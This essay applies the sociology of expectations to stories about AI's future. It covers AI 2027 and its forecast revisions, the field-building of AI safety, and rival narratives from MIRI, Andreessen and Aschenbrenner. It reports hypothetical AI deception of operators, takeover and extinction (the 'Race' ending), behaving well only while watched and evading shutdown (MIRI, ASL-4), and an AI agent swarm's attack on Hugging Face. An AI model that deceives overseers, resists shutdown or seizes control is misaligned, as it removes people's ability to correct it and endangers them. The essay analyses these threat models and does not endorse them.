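# How Stories About AI's Future Risks Assign Responsibility and Urgency

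## What does it mean to study a story about the future?

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future affect the present. It is a branch of science and technology studies (STS), a field that took shape in the 1960s and 1970s and examines how people make science and technology and how these in turn change society. Early researchers studied expectations about industrial membranes, high-definition television and pig organs. More recent ones have turned to artificial intelligence (AI), which has prompted both large promises and dire warnings.

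*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its warning as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and now leads a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. The agents take over programming and then AI research, so each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. The story then splits into two endings, both retold in an article, also titled *AI 2027*, in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin. In "Race", the United States and China put rivalry ahead of safety, and a superintelligent system deceives its operators and kills humanity with a biological weapon. In "Slowdown", the American government pools computing power, brings in outside overseers and forces the leading company to slow down. A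 small group of officials and executives ends up controlling a superintelligence, which they use mostly for humanity's benefit.

The plot depends on a few terms that recur in most arguments about AI's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans; *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes it as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. Alignment is making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, a young science that Kokotajlo thinks is closer to psychology than to engineering. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if everyone survived.

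Present harms are the damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance or the exploitation of workers. They are harder to separate from future risks than they once were. In 2026 a swarm of about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was a present harm, and Kokotajlo cited it to the senators as a sign of worse harms to come.

### Two questions about one forecast

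The obvious thing to do with a forecast is to check it, and the forecasters asked for this. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, they offered prizes for rival scenarios, and they wrote that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who was right. The answer has changed considerably so far. In January 2026, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian, the team had pushed its estimate for fully autonomous programming back from 2027 to the early 2030s. The year 2027 had been their single most likely date, but their median estimates were already later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines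 Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%.

Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in November, mainly because of this estimate, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones.

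Others read the evidence differently. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that milestone in 2027 somewhat below one half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing far shorter tasks than the 2025 scenario projected, and that the gap is widening. But Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR's estimate concerns, so the two bodies of evidence hardly overlap. Despite their differences, these writers all want to know what will happen and when.

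Another researcher could study how people are using the same scenario now, without waiting for 2027 to show whether its date was right. In May 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview about the AI arms race with China, as Antena 3 recounts. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence, and asked the government to intervene. He suggested, for example, that the companies might cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to a tenth. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote that if the superhuman researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. The 2025 scenario had carried a disclaimer that it was not a recommendation, but nineteen months later members of the same team were telling companies and governments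 what to do and how soon.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this change of question as a move from looking *into* the future to looking *at* it. An analyst who looks at the future studies how people in the present use ideas about it to gather resources, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty.

### Where the approach comes from

The idea is about ten years older than the phrase. *Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993), a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, followed technological promises in three settings. Inside the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped the agenda of a research project and protected it. In membrane technology, a social world formed around something that was still only a possibility. Van Lente used the race to build high-definition television to examine western culture's faith in technology in general.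 His central claim was that promises turn into requirements. When one person says what a technology could do, others come to feel they have to deliver it.

In 2000 Nik Brown, Brian Rappert and Andrew Webster edited *Contested Futures*, a volume whose contributors treated the future as something to analyse, not predict. Wyatt's chapter dealt with metaphors for the internet. Al Gore's "information superhighway", which now sounds like a cliché, once made one future for the network seem necessary. Brown's chapter examined the word "breakthrough", which scientists and journalists keep using although what it promises so often fails. Two years later scholars from sociology, economics, innovation studies and STS had a standing group for such work, the Expectations Network.

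Brown and Michael's 2003 study illustrates the method well. They interviewed surgeons, researchers, regulators and patients' representatives about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s this had seemed imminent, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A decade later, nearly all the interviewees described early promise followed by disappointment, but they disagreed about what that history meant for stem cells, the next great hope. One kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles because putting a pig's kidney into a person went "against basic biology" and stem cells did not. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles, because scientists who need money are under pressure to exaggerate.

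Brown and Michael pointed out that both speakers were helping to shape the outcome, without judging who was right about stem cells. The surgeon's optimism helped to build a field around stem cells, and the researcher's scepticism hindered it. Likewise, people who dismiss a forecast about AI also take part, because they are making a claim about the future themselves. When the neuroscientist Gary Marcus calls the 2027 scenario a work of fiction, or Naam argues that the famous charts are wrong, each may well be correct, but each also gives readers a reason to think there is more time.

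### Expectation, narrative and imaginary

*The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) takes its definition of expectations from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), which describes them as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". In this literature, unlike in everyday English, an expectation has to be voiced publicly. It is a statement about a technology's future, whether a promise or a warning, and can be as short as one sentence. Kokotajlo voiced an expectation when he told the senators that he would guess a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

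The field's early cases were mostly promises, but its tools for studying hype seem to suit warnings of doom too. Alvial-Palavicino counts concerns as expectations alongside promises, and the literature has dealt with frightening futures. Selin (2006), for example, described nanotechnology as full of promises and threats from its beginnings, including the fear of a "grey goo" that would multiply out of control.

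Performativity is a statement's capacity to help bring about or prevent what it describes. The standard example is Moore's law, the expectation that computing power will keep rising as its cost falls. Alvial-Palavicino explains that an association of semiconductor firms and researchers issued yearly forecasts and organised the industry around them, so the forecasts helped bring about the progress they predicted. She calls this an extreme case. Most expectations never materialise, and their influence is so diffuse that researchers can trace it only in hindsight.

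Performativity can also make a forecast less likely to come true. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters said this made the forecasts more informative, which seems fair. But if Congress took Kokotajlo's advice and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, nobody could conclude from that alone that he had been wrong, because his warning may have prevented it.

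Describing a story's effects does not settle whether the story is true. Brown and Michael insist on distinguishing representations of the future from actual events, since many influential futures never came to pass. A warning may also bring money and attention to the people who issue it and still be correct. The same rule must apply to promises of abundance and accounts of present harm. A company's promise isn't refuted by the fact that its investors profit from it, and the discrimination a critic documents is no less real because she has a cause to advance. It is harder to say whether studying expectations can help, even indirectly, in judging truth.

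Unlike an expectation, a narrative has characters, a sequence of causes and effects, and an implied lesson about what to do. Kokotajlo's 50% is only a probability, and a listener could react to it with alarm or a shrug. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain, competitors three to nine months behind it, and two rival governments. As automated research speeds up development, people lose track of what their machines are doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and added the second to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. There is no reason to doubt them, but despite their disclaimer, readers will draw a lesson from a story in which the same beginning leads to extinction when nobody slows down and to survival when a government steps in.

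A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable future that is reached through technology and backed by institutions. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in South Korea and the United States. South Koreans mostly imagined nuclear power as a means of national development, while the dominant American vision was of a risky technology that needed containing. They looked for these visions in national policies, infrastructure and protests as well as in speeches.

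By that standard, a detailed and attractive plan is not yet an imaginary. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a "positive vision" in which humanity puts off superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would become an imaginary if governments wrote it into treaties and budgets and citizens came to take it for granted. For now it is a narrative. A stronger candidate in 2026 is the vision of AI as a source of American power and wealth. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes President Donald Trump as resisting anything that might hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition and to the stock market. A president's opinion is not an imaginary either, but he can use institutions that a non-profit lacks.

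### Politicisation

Once presidents and senators take up rival accounts of the future, the subject has become political. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) use de Wilde and colleagues' definition of politicisation, which has three components: salience (people pay the issue more attention), expansion (more actors join in) and polarisation (opinion divides more sharply). They judge that AI has met all three conditions since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They describe enthusiasts who praise AI in messianic terms, "catastrophists" who fear uncontrollable systems, and critics who want attention on what existing systems are doing now. They studied 31 English-language texts, mostly by prominent technology commentators, which are good evidence that influential people disagree but much weaker evidence that the public is divided.

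Events in Washington at the end of 2026 fit the definition fairly well. AP reported in December that warnings about the pace of AI were getting louder, and that advocacy groups, technical experts and even industry leaders were urging Congress to act. Democrats were about to take control of Congress and were preparing to set limits that Trump was likely to resist. Some Republicans were also sceptical of the industry.

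Public attention to AI is harder to measure than it seems. The 2027 scenario included a prediction about it, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the forecasters' biggest error. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no rise.

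## How does a forecast come to bind people in the present?

Statements about the future can change what people do even if the wider public never hears of them. In a 1998 study, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip used the rise of membrane technology to explain how talk about a technology's future turns into programmes, budgets and jobs. Membranes are thin layers that let some substances through and hold others back. Engineers use them to take salt out of seawater and doctors use them to clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed, but few other people think much about them.

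### From a label to a field

The process begins with an umbrella term, a label that covers many kinds of research and hints at a benefit to society. A chemist who works on desalination and an engineer who builds artificial kidneys may have little to discuss, and both can do their work without the phrase "membrane technology". But the phrase lets people make claims about the whole field, such as that membrane technology will save energy or that their country is falling behind in it. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, describes "biotechnology" in the 1970s and "nanotechnology" in the late 1990s as buzzwords that promoters used to attract resources, and argues that naming a technology helps bring it into existence.

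Somebody then has to speak for the label. A researcher who becomes a spokesperson talks about the prospects of a field as well as her own experiments, although the field is still hardly more than a phrase. She also needs an audience willing to listen to promises, such as a ministry or a company whose staff already believe they should hear about new technologies early.

After that the promise begins to affect people who had no part in making it. A company that hears about the future of membranes has to decide whether to invest. Staying out is also a position, and its managers may have to defend it when a competitor goes in. Universities, suppliers and ministries make similar decisions while watching one another. This mutual positioning leads to agenda building, in which the participants settle which problems the field should solve and who will work on them. Research programmes and posts follow.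 By then "membrane technology" is a real field in which a graduate can look for a job.

Van Lente and Rip noticed that promoters seeking money present their field as strong, but also as doomed if nobody funds it. A funder needs to hear both claims, though they seem to conflict. The field's strength suggests that the money won't be wasted, and the threat of its decline is a reason to pay now.

They also used index figures from Chemical Abstracts, a service that catalogues the chemical literature. The number of papers under a label can rise because people are doing more research or because they have renamed research they were already doing. But relabelling is also evidence of the process, since a chemist who starts to call her work membrane technology is placing herself in that field.

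### When a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements, in what he calls a promise-requirement cycle. Once funders and colleagues accept a general promise, it turns into specific tasks, and progress on these supports the next promise. People are bound even if they have signed nothing, because others have made plans on the assumption that they will do their part.

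Joly describes a longer sequence, in which a promise about one of several options becomes a requirement and then a necessity. The other options may lose without ever failing a test, because they got no early funding. Molecular biologists promoting genetically modified crops, for example, presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Joly argues that the investment in modified crops then locked out ecological methods of farming. He admits that once people have chosen one option, nobody can be sure whether another would have been better.

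A promise needs both legitimacy and credibility to bind people. Joly uses "legitimacy" loosely to mean the reasons people freely accept limits on what they can do. Promoters often appeal to progress or claim there is no time to lose. In 2004 an American official went further and said it would be unethical to try to halt nanotechnology, given the suffering it might relieve. Credibility depends on whether specialists, companies and eventually the public believe the technology will work. Joly suggests promoters mostly seek legitimacy for the umbrella term and credibility for particular projects. But the two affect each other. When gene therapy failed to deliver, social scientists and the American drug regulator looked more critically at biotechnology as a whole.

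People who make promises also assign roles. Joly sums up their opening move as "You have a problem and I have the solution", which presents the listener as needing help and the speaker as the person they must go through to get it. He finds a similar division of roles in European innovation policy, where promoters develop the technology without much interference and citizens wait to become satisfied customers. This leaves no good role for a citizen who objects, so promoters tend to treat her as an enemy of innovation. Officials may have two roles, as advocates of the technology and as guardians of the public interest. *Sociology of Low Expectations*, a study of biomedicine, likewise describes how people who picture a future payoff also prescribe responsibilities to those who are supposed to bring it about.

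*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes "mutually binding obligations" between innovators, investors, consumers and regulators. Xenotransplantation provides a concrete example. A British official told Brown and Michael that the regulator's committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone had expected whole organs to come first. The committee's membership therefore reflected one version of the future, with no specialist in other uses, such as putting animal cells into the brain. Expected benefits also helped justify primate experiments that were among the most severe British law allowed. A member of the regulatory body later said that people had grossly overestimated these benefits.

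The obligations a forecast creates fall more heavily on some people than on others. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price without ever having to deliver what they promised, while investors, patients and public bodies usually suffer the consequences of failure. In Iceland, the company deCODE Genetics built its business on the population's genetic data. The government had pressed for citizens to be able to buy shares, and many invested large amounts of their own money. Brown recounts that the shares then fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

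Brown also uses van Lente's explanation of why such promises often collapse suddenly. As doubts grow, advocates have to work harder to keep up confidence, so their public claims may be strongest shortly before the promise fails. The British xenotransplantation company Imutran lost its funding from the drug maker Novartis almost overnight, amid leaked reports that negative findings had been concealed.

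### Using old futures to argue about new ones

After hopes for one technology collapse, people still have to decide what that means for the next. Brown and Michael distinguish "retrospecting prospects," which is remembering how people used to picture the future, from "prospecting retrospects," which is using those memories to make a case about the future now. Their interviewees had mostly similar memories of xenotransplantation, but a surgeon and a biotechnology researcher used those memories to draw opposite conclusions about stem cells.

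Brown and Michael try to explain the split with sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who produce a piece of knowledge tend to be unsure about it, because they know how much can go wrong in a laboratory. Committed opponents and competitors are also unsure, for other reasons. The people in between, who use the knowledge but didn't produce it, doubt it least. This fits the cautious researcher and the more hopeful surgeon fairly well, though Brown and Michael call their sample a small snapshot. They also have to explain why some scientists sound certain. They say that a scientist looking for investors is acting as a user of her own research, and can return to the laboratory and her doubts without feeling any contradiction.

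They also warn against a common circular argument about hype. People take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, then discount the hopes because it is young, even though the hopes are their only evidence of its stage. Joly has a related complaint about the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", in which excitement always gives way to disillusionment and then to steady progress. If disappointment is just a natural phase, nobody has to answer for the promise that caused it.

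Arguments about AI forecasts also use reviews of past predictions to make new ones. After the *AI 2027* team graded its old predictions, a reader might conclude from the slow start that there is plenty of time, or from the near misses that there is almost none. The grades alone support neither conclusion, because the reader also needs a reason to think that the next two years will resemble the last two.

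### Do warnings work like promises?

Most research on expectations deals with hope, but *Promising pessimism* (Tutton, 2011) examines documents that three biotechnology companies filed with the American financial regulator. Alongside their optimistic projections, the companies described failures, disappointments and losses that they hoped to avoid. One of the three was deCODE Genetics, which had attracted the Icelanders' savings and also described in its filings how it might fail.

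Tutton's case suggests that pessimism isn't always the opposite of promotion. A company can issue gloomy statements as part of raising money, and it can answer angry investors more easily if it has warned them. But these warnings are about the company's own fortunes, in a document where it has to disclose risks. The company isn't asking a government or a rival to do anything, so the case offers little evidence about whether a warning to the whole of society can bind people as a promise does.

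Climate change is evidence that a warning can bind people in the present. Joly's essay on promises opens with this example, in which people change their behaviour now once they are collectively convinced that nothing else will avert an unacceptable future. The early steps look much the same for a warning as for a promise. A term gains spokespeople, an audience feels it should listen, and institutions have to take a position.

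Unlike a promise, a warning succeeds when the thing it describes doesn't happen. A membrane researcher can show a funder a working membrane, but someone who has helped prevent a catastrophe can show only that life went on as usual, and funders may be slow to pay for that. In van Lente's cycle, results lead to the next promise. People who issue warnings have to rely on other evidence, such as near misses, laboratory demonstrations or smaller accidents. This may be one reason Kokotajlo told senators about the attack on Hugging Face.

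As a research field, AI safety depends on a promise as well as a warning. If people believe only that advanced AI will be a disaster, the obvious response is to stop building it. To give researchers a job, someone has to add that the right work could make the technology safe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) identifies this "implied promise" that people can deploy advanced AI while reducing its gravest risks. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* likewise notes that the machines that might destroy humanity are also supposed to bring it unimaginable benefits. Van Lente and Rip's steps apply most directly to the promise.

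### How "AI safety" became a field

Ahmed and colleagues trace the "AI safety" community to the early 2000s. It drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously. People who studied existential risk overlapped with both. "AI safety" gave them a common name, which was useful because hardly anyone objects to making AI safe.

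AI safety is a broad term, and people disagree about whom it covers. On the simplest definition, it includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, such as a study of discrimination in hiring software. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds this definition in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people often put research on present harms under a separate label, "AI ethics", and describe the two communities as opponents.

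Some of the field's early spokespersons were writers. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 11% listed the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential voice on AI risk, among the four main influences on their careers, while 25% listed university groups. Asya, who works at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports these figures in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.

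At first the community made its case mostly on its own web forums. It gained a larger audience in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed and colleagues partly credit this money with bringing the community's ideas to newspapers and government offices in under a year. But ChatGPT appeared in the same period and would have raised interest in AI's dangers without philanthropists' help. When Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, the fund dissolved. Imutran's programme had not survived losing its backer, but AI safety did, presumably because it already had other funders and many people who had planned their careers around it.

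Mutual positioning is easy to see among AI companies. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the British government's AI Security Institute had set up. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, this brought the fund's total to more than £27 million, for projects in subjects ranging from cryptography to cognitive science. OpenAI said that independent research was essential and that it would not influence the choice of projects. The gift cast OpenAI as a responsible developer and outside researchers as an independent check, with a government body choosing which of them to fund.

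Another company, Safe Superintelligence Inc, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts its reported funding at $8 billion, more than two hundred times the size of The Alignment Project. Investors could hardly have invested that much unless someone had first persuaded them that superintelligence was coming and that its safety was in doubt.

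Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities that build the field's agenda: online community-building (including career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Each helps to settle what the field should do. Newcomers learn from prizes which problems senior people in the field consider important, and from forecasts how long they have. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the forecast scenario *AI 2027* as a field-building project because such works are often someone's first introduction to the topic. The forecasters aimed for accuracy, but others in the field also value their scenario as a way to find recruits.

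The growth has been largely deliberate. Asya's team at Coefficient Giving exists to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. In its 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their four main influences. This is decent evidence that the grants helped people enter the field. However, the team was evaluating its own grants. It also surveyed people who were already in the field or close to it, so the survey provides little evidence of how many people heard the same message and chose not to join.

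By the simplest measure, the number of people working in it, AI safety has completed the journey van Lente and Rip describe. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Two training organisations estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will go through programmes in 2026. As with the membrane papers, the count depends on who applies the label. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one small organisation, BlueDot Impact, now work full time in AI safety. BlueDot may have taught a very large share of the field, the field may have grown quickly since 2025, or the two counts may rest on different definitions of the field.

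The guide also makes an appeal much like the membrane promoters'. It says that field-building works and has produced a thriving field, but is "badly neglected", and that the AI industry is growing faster than the effort to make it safe. These claims may all be true, but they are also what van Lente and Rip would expect from people who want a field to grow.

By late 2026 the AI safety field extended well beyond research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, was running on a $36 million grant. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that the field's supporters were also spending on American elections.

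### Where the comparison with membranes fails

The oddest thing about AI safety, compared with membrane technology, is its source of funding. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes founders and investors who are speeding up AI while paying for work on its effects. It names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among those funding research into threats to humanity. In September Stan reported that the next wave of safety funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since done so. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks what would happen to safety work if the leading companies lost 80% of their value.

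AI safety funders may have the most to give when the companies they worry about are doing best, a conflict that a membrane researcher doesn't face when their backers profit from membranes. One person who commented on Chen's questions found some consolation in the idea that if AI companies crashed, safety funding might also be much less valuable. That makes sense if a crash would mean slower progress and more time. It would be less reassuring if the companies lost their value for some other reason and the dangerous systems kept improving.

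The two fields also earned their credibility differently. Joly thinks a promise needs support from a core of specialists before it can survive in public. For membranes, that core could come from established disciplines such as chemistry. People worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual community outside the universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. In such a community, the people who judge a claim may have entered the field because they already believed it. The field is now less isolated, and 80,000 Hours notes that safety research appears regularly at major AI conferences.

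Finally, a buyer can tell whether a membrane's maker has kept the promise by measuring how much salt the membrane removes. No comparable test exists for a safe superintelligence. Singh explains that testing can reveal failures but can't prove that every serious problem is gone. The requirement that grew out of the promise may therefore never be met in a way that everyone accepts, and researchers can always sincerely say that more work is needed.

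Shazeda Ahmed is critical of the urgency in AI safety. The notes to a podcast interview with her, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe a community propped up by urgency that it keeps reproducing. People in the field would answer that the work feels urgent because AI systems keep getting more powerful and researchers still don't know how to control them. The field would keep growing and asking for money under either explanation, so its growth doesn't show which is right.

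## Which stories about AI's future compete?

The AI safety field developed around a story in which people build machines they can't control. At least five other stories compete with it for the attention of governments and the public. The people who tell these stories disagree about what AI will do and who the heroes and villains are. For example, an official who restrains AI companies saves humanity in one story and holds back life-saving medicine in another.

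### Losing control, quickly or slowly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, tells the starkest version. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, because computers are faster than brains and much easier to enlarge. It also argues that an AI that can finish long and difficult projects will have to pursue its goals persistently and work around obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when it plays to win. But according to MIRI, developers don't know how to choose those goals. They "grow" a system through training without designing its inner workings, and afterwards they can check little except how it behaves, which doesn't help much if the system has a reason to behave well while people are watching.

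MIRI argues that a superintelligence would want resources and freedom from interference, whatever its other goals. It could kill everyone without hating anyone, and MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. The machine might use up what people need to live, remove them as possible rivals, or make the Earth uninhabitable with waste heat from its building projects. MIRI asks readers to picture, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary humans. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although MIRI concedes that slow experiments would hold them back.

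MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Other worried experts give a wide range of figures. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has suggested 10% over twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%. The estimate depends heavily on whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. MIRI thinks the failures that matter most will appear only once a system is strong enough to take over, so people will get one try. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument could still give a much lower figure if they expect weaker systems to fail in the same ways first and the fixes to keep working as systems get stronger.

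The heroes, if there are any, are governments acting together. MIRI wants them to create an "off switch" for advanced AI by tracking the hardware, confining the work to a few monitored sites and agreeing in advance on how to order a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes their remedy as an immediate ban on all research that makes AI more capable, until some distant time when the prospects look better.

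People with similar fears may ask for less. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project researchers who made a plan for 2040 think people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human help. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, institutions can carry on without people and will have less reason to respond to what they want, even if nobody intends this. A company that keeps its human managers may lose to one that replaces them, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies will tend to listen to those companies. People might even grow richer for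 a while, but by the time they object, their strikes and votes may have little effect.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar contrast in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A "decisive" risk is a sudden catastrophe of the kind MIRI describes. An "accumulative" risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and the erosion of trust. These weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Institutions fail in this second scenario, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that may run very smoothly without people.

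Neither version has an obvious villain or an obvious moment to switch the AI off. The remedies are therefore diffuse, and include watching for harms across many parts of society, measuring how much influence people still have, and protecting their part in important decisions. A ban on superintelligence might not be enough, since weaker systems could cause much of the displacement. The story is also hard to test while it is happening. When a bank replaces its loan officers with software, for example, it is hard to tell whether this is a step towards human powerlessness or just ordinary automation.

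### Reasons to go faster

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that people escaped poverty because technology and markets reinforce each other. Inventions lower prices, which leaves people with money for other things, and their spending rewards more invention. He expects AI to speed up this cycle as "a universal problem solver". Together with abundant energy, it could eventually make every physical product as cheap as a pencil. He would like to see 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets.

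The danger in this story is delay. Andreessen thinks AI can prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and he calls deaths that result from holding it back "a form of murder". His heroes are the people who build things, and his remedy is to leave them free to build. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and he lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among them. Researchers who worry about extinction often argue with those who worry about discrimination, but Andreessen sees both groups as part of the same campaign against technology. His firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation about it.

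Andreessen and MIRI both discuss comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker partner. Andreessen concludes that a free market will provide plenty of jobs however good the technology becomes. MIRI answers that the stronger party can also stop trading. Once people had cars, they didn't look for other work for their horses, and they turned many of them into glue. Ricardo's principle can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that both sides will trade peacefully and doesn't guarantee the weaker one enough to live on. The dispute is over whether AI will remain in people's service, as in Andreessen's story, where "all the machines work for us", or end up working for itself, as in MIRI's.

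Andreessen's future is probably easier to picture than MIRI's. A 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect contrasts the rich imagery of abundance, such as cured diseases and journeys into space, with the abstract language of losing control over a superintelligence, which has no equivalent of the mushroom cloud. MIRI can hardly supply such an image, since it thinks nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. *AI 2027* instead describes a detailed sequence of events, which helps readers imagine its scenario but also gives critics specific claims to attack.

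Another argument for speed is the danger of losing to a rival. Andreessen touches on it when he warns that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, built his story around it in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage to whoever has it first. In his account, China might steal the designs from poorly guarded American companies, so the United States must lock down its laboratories and keep its lead, and the government will eventually have to take charge. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, making the same basic point: "We should arm democracies with AI."

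The story of a national race suits governments better than Andreessen's does. He counts "statism" among his enemies, but a national race needs a state to guard secrets, clear land for power stations and keep advanced chips from the other side. A person can also believe that superintelligence might destroy humanity and, for that reason, want a careful democracy to build it first. MIRI cites Amodei in arguing that the danger is real. In an interview he said that his company might reach "ASL-4", a level Anthropic associates with AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, between 2025 and 2028.

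MIRI thinks the race is a mistake because whoever builds a superintelligence with current methods, democracy or dictatorship, will lose control of it, so it makes no difference who is first. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If that is likely, the order in which countries finish could matter enormously. Critics who call the race an excuse for what companies want to do anyway raise a separate question about responsibility, and answering it wouldn't show whether the winner would be in control.

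### Starting from the AI people already have

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Its critics included the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. In their story, companies exploit workers, take other people's data, fill the internet with synthetic media and gather power into a few hands (DAIR, 2023).

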